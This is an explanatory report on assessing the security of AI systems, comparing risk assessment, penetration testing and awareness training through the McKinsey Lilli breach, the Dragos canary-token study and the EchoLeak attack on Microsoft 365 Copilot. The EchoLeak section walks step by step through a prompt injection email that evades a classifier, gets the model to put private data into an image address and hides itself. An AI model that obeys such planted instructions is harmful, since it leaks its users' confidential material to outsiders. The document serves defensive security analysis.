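# Security and Vulnerability Assessment of AI Models as a Control Separate from Risk Assessment

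## Risk assessment, vulnerability assessment and awareness training

A vulnerability assessment is a technical examination of a particular computer system that looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit and records evidence of each one. Organisations have long assessed their networks, servers and business software this way. They now also run artificial intelligence (AI) inside those systems, for example in chat assistants that answer customers or programs that read email and act on it. Many organisations handle the security of this AI through risk assessment, in which they judge what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and through security awareness training, in which staff learn to recognise threats and act safely. Regulators and standards bodies have not all taken the same position on whether organisations also need a separate technical check of the AI itself.

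The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports that 64% of organisations assessed the security of their AI tools in 2026, up from 37% in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 40% reported periodic reviews and 24% a single assessment, while roughly a third had no process for checking AI security before deployment. These percentages do not show how thorough the checks were, since a "process" could be a questionnaire that the vendor fills in or a week of attempted break-ins.

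### What each activity is for

| Activity | Question | Who does it | What they examine | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? | Risk managers, with the people who own the system and depend on it | Threats, known weaknesses, existing safeguards, and what the organisation stands to lose | A ranked list of risks |
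| Vulnerability assessment | What could an attacker do to this system as it stands today? | Security engineers and testers, sometimes from outside | The system itself | A list of findings, with evidence for each |
| Security awareness training | Will our people recognise an attack and respond properly? | Security staff and trainers | What staff know and how they behave | Trained people |

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* treats risk as a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it happens. For a deliberate attack, assessors first estimate how likely someone is to attempt it within a set period, such as the next year, by judging the adversary's intentions, abilities and choice of targets. They then estimate how likely an attempt is to cause harm, and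 combine the two estimates into an overall likelihood. They assess the size of the harm separately. NIST prescribes no formula, and an organisation may work in dollars and percentages or in words like "low" and "high". Either way, the result becomes outdated as systems and threats change.

NIST's glossary defines *vulnerability assessment* as a "systematic examination of an information system or product", done partly to "provide data" for predicting how well security measures will work. Assessors review configurations, logs and written policies, and they also test the system. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines testing as operating the system under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. Assessors then trace the causes of what they found and recommend fixes. NIST considers testing more accurate than review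 alone but narrower, because testers, unlike attackers, have limited time and avoid techniques that might crash the system.

Awareness training changes how employees behave but does not change the system. A trained employee may notice that an email supposedly from a supplier has strange grammar and an unfamiliar sender, and report it. This can stop an attack that depends on an employee making a mistake, but it has no effect on an attack that no employee sees.

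### Four controls in one catalogue

A control is a safeguard or procedure that an organisation puts in place and an auditor can check. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls for US federal systems, has separate entries for risk assessment, vulnerability assessment and awareness training, and splits vulnerability assessment into two.

Under RA-3 (risk assessment), an organisation identifies threats to the system and vulnerabilities in it, and determines the likelihood and magnitude of harm from events such as unauthorised access or disclosure. It documents the results and updates them on a schedule it sets or when something significant changes.

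Under RA-5 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning), an organisation scans its system and applications for weaknesses at set intervals and whenever someone reports a new vulnerability that might affect the system. NIST advises using tools that label their findings with entries from CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that organisations can tell when they have the same flaw.

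CA-8 covers penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to show what an attacker could reach. NIST says this goes beyond automated scanning because skilled testers imitate an adversary to find out whether a suspected weakness is exploitable. An optional extension adds red-team exercises, in which testers have more freedom in imitating an attacker and may target the organisation's staff and business processes as well as its machines.

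AT-2, the training control, requires training for all users of a system, including senior executives and contractors, when they start and at intervals afterwards. NIST lists methods ranging from posters and logon messages to unannounced fake phishing attempts.

RA-3 overlaps with the two technical controls, RA-5 and CA-8. Its first task includes identifying vulnerabilities, and one definition of risk assessment in NIST's glossary "incorporates threat and vulnerability analyses". But RA-5 and CA-8 require someone to examine the system itself, and nothing in the wording of RA-3 does. NIST says that risk assessments "can" take testing results into account, along with design information and facts about suppliers. An assessor who fills in the vulnerabilities from the vendor's documentation and last year's report has therefore arguably complied with RA-3 without having done RA-5.

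Vulnerability assessment also depends on risk assessment. Organisations fix what they find under RA-5 "in accordance with an organizational assessment of risk", and use risk assessments to decide how independent their penetration testers need to be. A scan of a large network can find far more flaws than anyone can repair in a week, and its results alone are a poor guide to which ones matter to the business. Timing is another reason to keep the two activities separate. An unchanged server can become vulnerable overnight because a researcher has published a flaw in its software, and an annual risk review is likely to catch this too late.

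FedRAMP, the US programme for authorising cloud services for federal use, applies this separation in practice. It republishes the catalogue with its own requirements added. Its *Risk Assessment (RA)* page, based on the May 2026 version of the catalogue, lists RA-3 and RA-5 as separate items in the requirement sets for Classes B, C and D. Its *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* page also lists CA-8 as a separate item, and adds independent testers and red-team exercises for Classes C and D. A cloud provider in those classes therefore cannot submit a risk report in place of a penetration test.

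### The model and the system around it

All of this applies to ordinary systems. To ask whether it also works for AI, we need to separate two things that people often call by the same name.

An AI model is the trained mathematical object that turns an input into an output. It consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever copies the weights has the model. An AI system is the model plus the software, data, accounts and tools connected to it. A company that rents a language model from a developer over the internet runs an AI system but may never hold the weights. If the company's assistant can search a customer database, the database connection and the account the assistant uses to log in are both part of the system.

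In principle, a vulnerability assessment of a system should include its AI model. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a planned set of AI versions of the SP 800-53 controls, includes training data, model weights and configuration settings among system components. (Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies must call AI "super intelligence".) The usual definitions of a vulnerability are also broad enough to cover models. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of reported software flaws, defines a vulnerability on its *Vulnerability* page as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. A model that reveals a stranger's medical history when asked in the right way easily fits this definition.

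In the ordinary catalogue, though, NIST's discussion of RA-5 mentions that organisations might overlook weaknesses in routers, printers, scanners and copiers. It describes scanning for missing patches and for network ports that should not be open, and suggests analysing the code of custom software. None of these examples involves entering prompts into a model and examining its responses.

Three kinds of weakness matter for the comparison. Unauthorised access means that someone gets into the system, or reaches its data or weights, without permission, for example by using a stolen password or a flaw in a web page. In a data breach, information reaches someone who has no right to it. This can happen without a break-in, for example when an assistant with legitimate access to a file gives its contents to the wrong person. A model-level weakness is a vulnerability in how the model behaves or was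 trained. Attackers exploit such a weakness in prompt injection, where they supply text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of its operator or user. They can also create a weakness by data poisoning, which is planting material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour they want.

These categories overlap because unauthorised access and data breach describe what an attacker achieves, while a model-level weakness describes where the flaw is. For example, a prompt injection that makes an assistant email a contract to an outsider involves both a model-level weakness and a data breach.

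*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI, of which 53.6% targeted weaknesses in the model, 35.2% in the data and 11.2% in deployment. These percentages are better evidence of what AI security researchers have catalogued than of what attackers mostly do, because the records come from a dataset built on MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques specific to attacking AI. An ordinary break-in to an AI company's servers is less likely to be included in such a dataset, so the percentages are not a reliable estimate of the odds a typical company faces.

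Scanning depends on lists of known flaws, and in the same review Krawczyk and colleagues looked at what exists for AI. The AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue run by volunteers and researchers, had 40 vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten public reports. Its categories mix ordinary software vulnerabilities and overly permissive interfaces with model theft, data poisoning and model inversion (working backwards from a model's outputs to the data it learned from). Some flaws in AI products also receive CVE entries, so the database is not a complete list, but a scanner that relied on it would have few flaws to check for.

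*Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University commissioned by the UK government, tries to distinguish AI-specific weaknesses from software weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to maintenance. It concludes that AI brings complex risks which traditional practices "may not sufficiently address". The researchers reviewed published literature, collected 23 case studies of real and theoretical attacks, and interviewed five client organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some of the clients did not know that their organisation used AI. Others knew the risks but had nobody in-house able to assess them. Five interviews are too few to generalise from, as the researchers largely acknowledge. The study is also a good example of a risk assessment, because an insurer could learn from it that assistants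 of a certain kind sometimes leak data, but not whether its own assistant does.

### An invented example: the insurer's chat assistant

Suppose an insurer gives its customers a chat assistant that answers questions about claims. The assistant can read customer files, and its instructions tell it to discuss a file only with the customer concerned. (The company and all the numbers here are invented.)

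The insurer's risk team follows the steps described above. It thinks there is an even chance that somebody will make a serious attempt, in the next year, to get another customer's file out of the assistant. It has no test results. Going by the vendor's documentation, it guesses that one serious attempt in five would succeed. Half of one fifth is 10%. The team puts the cost of a leak at $2 million, including legal fees, compensation and lost business, and multiplies:

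> 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 expected loss per year

Then the insurer commissions a test. The testers create a file for a fictitious customer, log in as somebody else, and try 100 times to make the assistant reveal the file. They succeed 30 times, so their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 30%.

It is tempting to write 30% into the risk assessment in place of 10%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 30% is the chance of success per try, and a real attacker would not give up after one. If every try had an independent 30% chance, ten tries would all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so an attacker who made ten would get the file about 97% of the time. (Tries are not really independent. An attacker who hits on a phrasing that works can keep using it, and one who never finds it may fail all day.) The team therefore replaces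 "one serious attempt in five" with "nearly every serious attempt". It has learned nothing new about whether anybody will try, so it keeps that estimate at one half. The likelihood of a leak within the year is now about 50%:

> 0.50 × $2,000,000 = $1,000,000 expected loss per year

The difference could easily change a decision. For example, the insurer might be able to remove the risk entirely by spending $300,000 a year to rebuild the connection so that the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's file. This fix would cost more than it saves under the first estimate, but much less than it saves under the second.

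The test supplied evidence that the risk estimate had lacked, but it had no bearing on the $2 million figure. The testers would have recorded the same 30 leaks if the files had held only harmless information. They might have established how many files one conversation can expose, which would help in estimating the cost of a leak, but that cost also depends on privacy law, the insurer's contracts and how its customers react. NIST likewise notes that the severity of vulnerabilities in general depends on context. Deciding how much a fix is worth therefore still requires a risk assessment.

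Awareness training would not have changed either number much, because the attacker in this example talks to the assistant with no employee involved. A developer who knew about such attacks might have restricted the database connection from the start, but a general course on suspicious emails would not have covered this kind of attack.

### A separate assessment or a wider one

The insurer clearly benefits from testing its chat assistant, but it is less obvious that this requires a new kind of test with its own name and its own entry in the audit. The insurer may already pay for penetration testing every year, and it could ask the testers to include the assistant, which is an application like any other. NIST says penetration testing is especially important when moving from older to newer technology, although its example is a change of network protocols. On this view, AI adds items to the existing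 assessments, and a second assessment would mostly add paperwork.

The case for a separate assessment is that the existing testers' skills may not cover the model. NIST describes them as experts in networks, operating systems and applications. A team with only those skills could check the insurer's login page, servers and patches, find no problems, and write a truthful report without mentioning that the assistant will discuss other people's claims. The insurer might then assume the report covers the AI, since the AI is part of the system. A weakness planted during training could be even harder for such a team to find, because the code around the model would look normal.

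Krawczyk and colleagues regard traditional threat intelligence, the gathering and sharing of information about attackers, as a solid foundation that was not designed for AI-specific risks. They want to keep part of it and build the rest. The same could be true of vulnerability assessment, though the answer may differ between the three kinds of weakness. For example, ordinary testers already look for unprotected web addresses that would let an intruder reach an AI system. A separate AI assessment is justified only for weaknesses that risk assessors, trained staff and competent testers with the AI in their scope would all miss.

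## Unauthorised access to McKinsey's Lilli through ordinary software flaws

Lilli is an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023. Employees use it to chat with a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. On 28 February 2026, an automated hacking program built by CodeWall, a security start-up, found a way into Lilli's live database. CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open entry points the next day. Nearly everything known about how the intrusion worked comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March.

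McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that a researcher reported a vulnerability in Lilli and says the company fixed it within hours. It also says that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence" that this researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

### How the program got in

The program started with a domain name and no password. It found Lilli's technical documentation on the open internet. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where the software accepts requests from other programs, and 22 of them worked without a login.

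One of the 22 wrote users' search queries to the database, and the program attacked it with SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. SQL is the language in which software sends commands to a database. If software builds a command by pasting in whatever the user typed, a user who types SQL can change what the command does. The usual defence is to send the user's text separately, marked as data, so that the database never runs it.

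Lilli's developers had protected the search text this way but not the label attached to it. A request consists of pairs such as `"query": "steel prices in Brazil"`, where `query` is the field name and the rest is the value. The software pasted the field name straight into the command. A simplified version might look like this (CodeWall did not publish the real one):

> `INSERT INTO searches (query) VALUES (?)`

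The question mark is a placeholder for the user's text, which is safe. But anyone who replaces the field name `query` with a fragment of SQL can write part of the command. Field names normally come from the developer's own web page, which may be why nobody protected them, but an outsider can write a request by hand and use any text as a field name.

CodeWall's program detected the flaw because the field names it sent reappeared in the database's error messages. It made fifteen attempts, using each error to work out a little more of the database command, until live data came back. It then combined the injection with a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories. The second flaw was that the software returned a record to anyone who supplied its identifier, without checking whether they were authorised to see it.

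No step in this account involves sending a prompt to the model. Michael D'Angelo draws the same conclusion in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, although his company, Promptfoo, sells tests for AI and might have preferred an explanation specific to AI.

### What the program could reach

CodeWall has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and its post ends by inviting companies to sign up for its testing service. Its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was its only employee (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). He also told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack cost $20 in AI usage fees. McKinsey has not confirmed any of the figures below.

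| What CodeWall reported | Its figure | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to reach the database | 2 hours | None |
| Chat messages, stored unencrypted | 46.5 million | None, though the scale is plausible |
| Files | 728,000 | A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were elsewhere and "never at risk" |
| User accounts | 57,000 | More than McKinsey's entire staff |
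| AI assistants set up by users or teams | 384,000 | None |
| Passages of research that the assistant searches | 3.68 million | None |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95 | None |

The message count can at least be compared with Lilli's usage, which CodeWall puts at more than 500,000 prompts a month. Thirty months at that rate would produce 15 million prompts, or 30 million messages if each prompt got one reply. The total of 46.5 million is high but not absurd, because usage may have exceeded 500,000 prompts a month and automated agents may have sent some of the messages.

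CodeWall describes the 57,000 accounts as those of every employee on the platform, but it puts McKinsey's workforce at a little over 43,000, and the Financial Times puts it at 40,000. Former employees, contractors and test accounts could make up the difference. The dispute about the files matters more. CodeWall says that the file names alone were sensitive and that it had found direct download addresses, but neither statement means that it opened the documents.

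D'Angelo notes that outsiders cannot confirm the counts or every step of the attack because CodeWall withheld the exact text it sent. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended his post before publication. If so, the firm had a chance to object to the numbers, but that does not mean it endorsed them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" for CodeWall's claims and lists separately what McKinsey confirmed.

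CodeWall's figures and McKinsey's "no evidence" can both be true. CodeWall was mostly describing what it could have read, and a program can count the rows in a table without reading them. CodeWall says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws and their scope. McKinsey's finding depends on the quality of the logs its investigators had.

### Changing the answers without changing the code

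CodeWall says the injection also let it write to the database, which held Lilli's system prompts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each user's question. Lilli's prompts covered how to answer, how to cite sources and what to refuse.

In a system built like this, the software fetches the system prompt from the database each time an employee asks a question, then sends both to the model. Anyone who edits the stored prompt therefore changes the next answer. The model's weights and the program code stay the same, so a check for altered files or suspicious new software would find nothing.

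In a hypothetical case, an intruder adds one line telling Lilli to assume 4% long-term growth whenever it values a company, where a consultant would have used 2%. A common formula divides a company's annual cash flow by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With annual cash flow of $10 million and a discount rate of 9%, the change raises the valuation from $143 million to $200 million. A careful consultant might notice the 4%, but one in a hurry might trust the firm's own tool and give the client the higher figure.

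CodeWall does not report changing any prompts, and McKinsey's statement does not mention prompts. CodeWall's warning that an edited prompt "leaves no log trail" is too broad, because a company can configure a database to record every change and a web server to record every request. It is not known whether McKinsey had done so.

### Which control would have caught it

A risk assessment could easily have ranked Lilli among McKinsey's most sensitive systems because so much client work passes through it. That ranking would have been a good reason to test Lilli, but discussion alone would not have revealed that the software pasted field names into SQL. Awareness training would not have helped either, because the attack did not rely on tricking employees.

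A conventional penetration test could have found the way in, since testers routinely try each documented endpoint without a login. The injection was harder to find, but D'Angelo points out that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, already warns in its standard advice that the usual defence does not protect table and column names. A thorough web tester therefore had reason to test them.

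Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers failed to find the flaw for more than two years, and that CodeWall also failed to find it with ZAP, a widely used free scanner. This is evidence against relying on ordinary testing, but Price sells an alternative to those tests, and he does not say whether the testers' instructions covered Lilli's endpoints. If his account is right, McKinsey needed more thorough or more frequent testing of its web software, which is separate from testing the model. A few weeks after getting into Lilli, CodeWall also got into Pyxis, an AI tool at the rival consultancy Bain, and viewed nearly 10,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*.

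The prompts are a better argument for AI expertise. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, told The Stack that the flaws were classic but that traditional frameworks have no category for silently changing how an assistant reasons. That is an exaggeration, since preventing unauthorised changes to data is one of the oldest aims of computer security. A conventional tester would have reported write access to the live database as a critical finding, and fixing the flaw would have protected the prompts from this attack along with the rest of the data.

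But the same tester would have had little reason to single out one table of text among many. An assessor who knew what the table was for would ask who can edit it, whether the firm keeps earlier versions, and whether anyone would notice a change. D'Angelo recommends auditing prompts, retrieval settings and access rules for this reason. After a break-in, that assessor would also compare the live prompts with a trusted copy before letting staff rely on the assistant again. These checks go beyond a web test, though an organisation could include them by adding a page to the testers' instructions.

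### Do AI breaches usually begin outside the model?

Other well-known cases look similar to Lilli. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and the researchers could have run commands on it. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. An ordinary scan for open network ports would have found the problem, and an intruder would not have needed SQL injection.

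Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses Lilli alongside another set of exposed databases, which contained voice recordings. It treats the exposure as a familiar failure that did more harm because the company logged every interaction for training or quality checks. AI products often collect far more conversation than the software they replace, so the same mistake can expose much more data.

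Well-known cases are a poor sample because researchers can look for open databases from outside and like to publish what they find. IBM's annual breach survey is broader, and its 2026 edition covered 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Over 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, up from 13% of 600 organisations in the 2025 edition. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), applications or plug-ins.

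These results fit the Lilli and DeepSeek cases well, but they do not show that AI breaches seldom begin in the model. The two leading causes account for at most 54% of the breaches, so at least 46% had other causes. The sample is also small, since a fifth of 602 organisations is about 120, and 27% of those is roughly 32. Even if the 120 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

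Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, compared with 97% in 2025. These figures don't show that missing controls caused the breaches. That would require evidence that organisations without an AI breach had the controls more often, and the survey covers only organisations that had been breached in some way. If 92% of all companies lack these controls, the figure is no evidence that the controls help. IBM also sponsors the research and sells security products, including ones for controlling AI. This may influence which questions the survey includes and which answers IBM puts in the headline, though it is no reason to think the numbers are false.

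The most serious limitation is that victims can report only the attacks they noticed. A stolen password may leave a login from an unusual country in the records, but a prompt injection may leave only a slightly odd conversation among millions, and poisoned training data that makes a model's answers subtly wrong may leave no sign. So a survey of victims will probably undercount attacks on models relative to attacks on servers. The collection of 500 attacks discussed earlier has the opposite bias, so neither source gives a reliable ratio of the two.

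### Two million traceable secrets

Dragos, which mainly secures industrial equipment, looked for theft without relying on victims to notice it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos seeded two million AI prompts with canary tokens. These are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of one reveals a leak.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the method. Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent the prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained web links and credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service AWS. Each secret appeared in only one place, so when somebody tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked and which company had been handling it.

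Dragos found intruders inside three inference providers, companies that run AI models on their own servers and sell access to them. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, though the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, an attacker copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred planted keys. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours and searched the accounts for more credentials. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' prompts, which the providers were processing alongside the planted ones (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

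Some of the requests the attacker copied had never reached a model, because the provider had rejected them first. This suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, so even a perfectly secure model would not have prevented the copying.

Other leaks required no break-in. On a marketplace where individuals resell access to AI models, some sellers offered the lowest prices and logged what customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into the researchers' test servers. One of the leaked keys had passed through a routing service that quietly forwarded part of its traffic to the marketplace, so the customer could not have known the marketplace was involved.

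Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it does not name, had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The lab opened links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or for "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts. An opened link does not prove that a person read the prompt, since security software often checks links automatically. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax later gave this explanation for some links it had opened, and said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed. But automatic checking does not explain one case well, in which somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

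The study proves that these leaks happened but does not show how common they are, because the two million figure counts prompts rather than providers and the prompts were not a random sample. A thief who copied prompts but never tried the keys would also have gone unnoticed, so there were at least three breaches.

Suppliers' own notices describe similarly ordinary causes. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, open-source software for running language models, to run commands on one of its servers. The intruder could have watched customers' requests, including those in "confidential mode". SGLang is AI software, but vulnerability scanners look for this kind of flaw, which lets outsiders run commands.

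Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. Faisal explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) that the company had saved samples of these prompts for testing, and that an AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to the collection. An intruder downloaded the collection, which included five planted credentials. An AI made the mistake, but human programmers have accidentally published passwords for decades, and tools that search code for them already exist.

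### What a customer can see inside a supplier

An organisation that tests its own AI system can check its own side of the connection, including what its software puts into prompts, which supplier it has chosen and whether the privacy settings are on. These checks are worthwhile because the settings are easy to misread. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, by default allows providers that may store data. Opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. A customer who wants to prevent both training and storage has to choose a stricter setting.

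The customer cannot scan the supplier's servers without permission, and its own side of the connection would have revealed little about the breaches that Dragos found. Some of the stolen requests had the correct settings, but as Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The supplier may also rely on other suppliers. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking application. A company that assessed Notion thoroughly could still have missed Fireworks. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that prompts took and found several hundred systems it could not identify.

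A customer can plant its own canary tokens, as Dragos recommends. If someone uses one, the customer has strong evidence of a leak somewhere along the route, but a leak may also go undetected. Suppose a thief copies 1% of a provider's traffic and tries one in ten of the keys it contains. Each planted key then has a 0.1% chance of being used. A customer who plants 100 keys would detect the theft with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 2,000 keys, the probability would be about 86%. These figures assume that the thief takes requests at random, but the attacker in the largest breach took everything for short periods, so a customer who had planted its keys a week earlier might have seen nothing.

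It makes more sense for a large intermediary to run such tests for many customers. After the Dragos study, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company was adapting the method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. OpenRouter removed three providers, which it did not name, and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. Contracts and technical standards can also require suppliers to test themselves and report breaches, but suppliers cannot report breaches they have not detected.

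The remaining option is to run the model in-house, so that prompts never leave the organisation. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams this makes sense only for their most sensitive work. Running the model in-house also makes the organisation responsible for the servers, passwords and endpoints that its suppliers had been failing to secure. McKinsey built Lilli for its own staff, and the flaws were in its own software.

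## EchoLeak, a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. An employee can ask it to summarise last week's emails or find the latest figures for a project, and it searches their mailbox, files and chats for the answer. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June.

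CodeWall's program got into Lilli's database without sending the model a prompt. EchoLeak, by contrast, relied on the model to send the data out. The attacker had no access to Copilot, which only employees can use.

### How an email became a leak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of the attack, which had five steps.

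1. Copilot had to find the email. Before the model answers a question, Copilot's software searches for related passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker cannot know what an employee will ask, so Aim wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary office subjects and repeated its instructions in each.
2. The email had to pass a filter. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch messages written to manipulate Copilot. Aim worded its instructions as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through.
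3. The model had to follow the instructions. When the employee asked a question that matched the email, the model received the question, the email and the employee's private material together. It picked out the most sensitive information, as the email asked, and wrote it into a web address.
4. The address had to stay in the answer. A web address can carry extra text, and whoever runs the site can read it. Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
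5. The browser had to contact the attacker. A link would have needed a click, so Aim had the model write the address of an image, which browsers load automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but the list included a Teams service that fetches other web pages on request. That service passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

The email also told the model not to mention it. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

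The attack could reach only what was in the model's prompt at the time, such as the conversation and the documents Copilot had retrieved. An employee who asked about holiday rules would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a merger. The attacker also had to wait for an employee to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 ("high"). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the ratings behind both scores. Both sets of ratings describe an easy attack that needed no account or user action and could expose a great deal of confidential information. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might be able to alter some data. Neither score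 measures how likely anyone is to try the attack.

No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the exploitation status as "none". A company can search its own Copilot records, but only Microsoft can check across all its customers, so outsiders cannot verify its statement that none were affected.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a live AI product, though the leaked data belonged to a test. Willison (2025), a programmer who linked to Ravia's post under the same title, describes the attack as an extended version of ones that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Aim makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or could extract only limited kinds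 of data.

### Why the model followed the email

A language model reads its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved email, and all of them affect the model's answer. Developers can put labels around the email, as Reddy and Gujral recommend, and train the model to ignore instructions inside the labels. This makes an attack less likely to work, but the labels are just more text in the same sequence, and the email must still affect the answer for the model to be able to summarise it.

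Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, but placeholders fix it completely wherever developers can use them, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains. They work because SQL has a strict grammar, so the database can parse the command without looking at the user's text. Ordinary language doesn't separate instructions from data this way, and even a person can be unsure which text should count as an instruction. If an employee tells Copilot to do whatever Anna asks in her email, the email is data but also contains instructions that Copilot ought to follow.

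Filters can help, but work email is full of requests, and an attacker's request can look like any other. If a company receives 100,000 emails a day and its filter wrongly blocks one legitimate email in a thousand, Copilot would ignore 100 legitimate emails every day. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate emails. Ravia adds that good collections of real prompt injections for training such filters are scarce.

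Steve Wilson, a co-founder of OWASP's generative AI security project, has changed his mind about the comparison with SQL. In an article by the software security company ReversingLabs, he says that three years ago prompt injection seemed like something careful developers could largely avoid, but that this was wrong. He thinks models are getting better at resisting manipulation but attackers are improving faster, though he gives no figures for either. At a conference in June 2026, another OWASP researcher, Ariel Fogel, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

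Microsoft could therefore close the path that Aim had found without removing the underlying weakness. Other products could also leak data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the assistant search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from the assistant's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might not have detected it.

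### What each control could have found

Awareness training could have done almost nothing to prevent the attack, because the employee only used Copilot for its intended purpose and the email contained no attachment or obvious trick. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no user behaviour or administrator's setting could have prevented it. Training might have helped a little against Aim's first version, which needed the employee to click a link, but that link would have appeared in an answer from the company's own assistant, where most people would have little reason to distrust it.

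A risk assessment could easily have listed "Copilot leaks confidential data". Willison warns about systems with the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people and a way of sending data out. A good assessor could have seen from Microsoft's documentation that Copilot had the first two. The third was much harder to see because Microsoft had put safeguards in place to block it.

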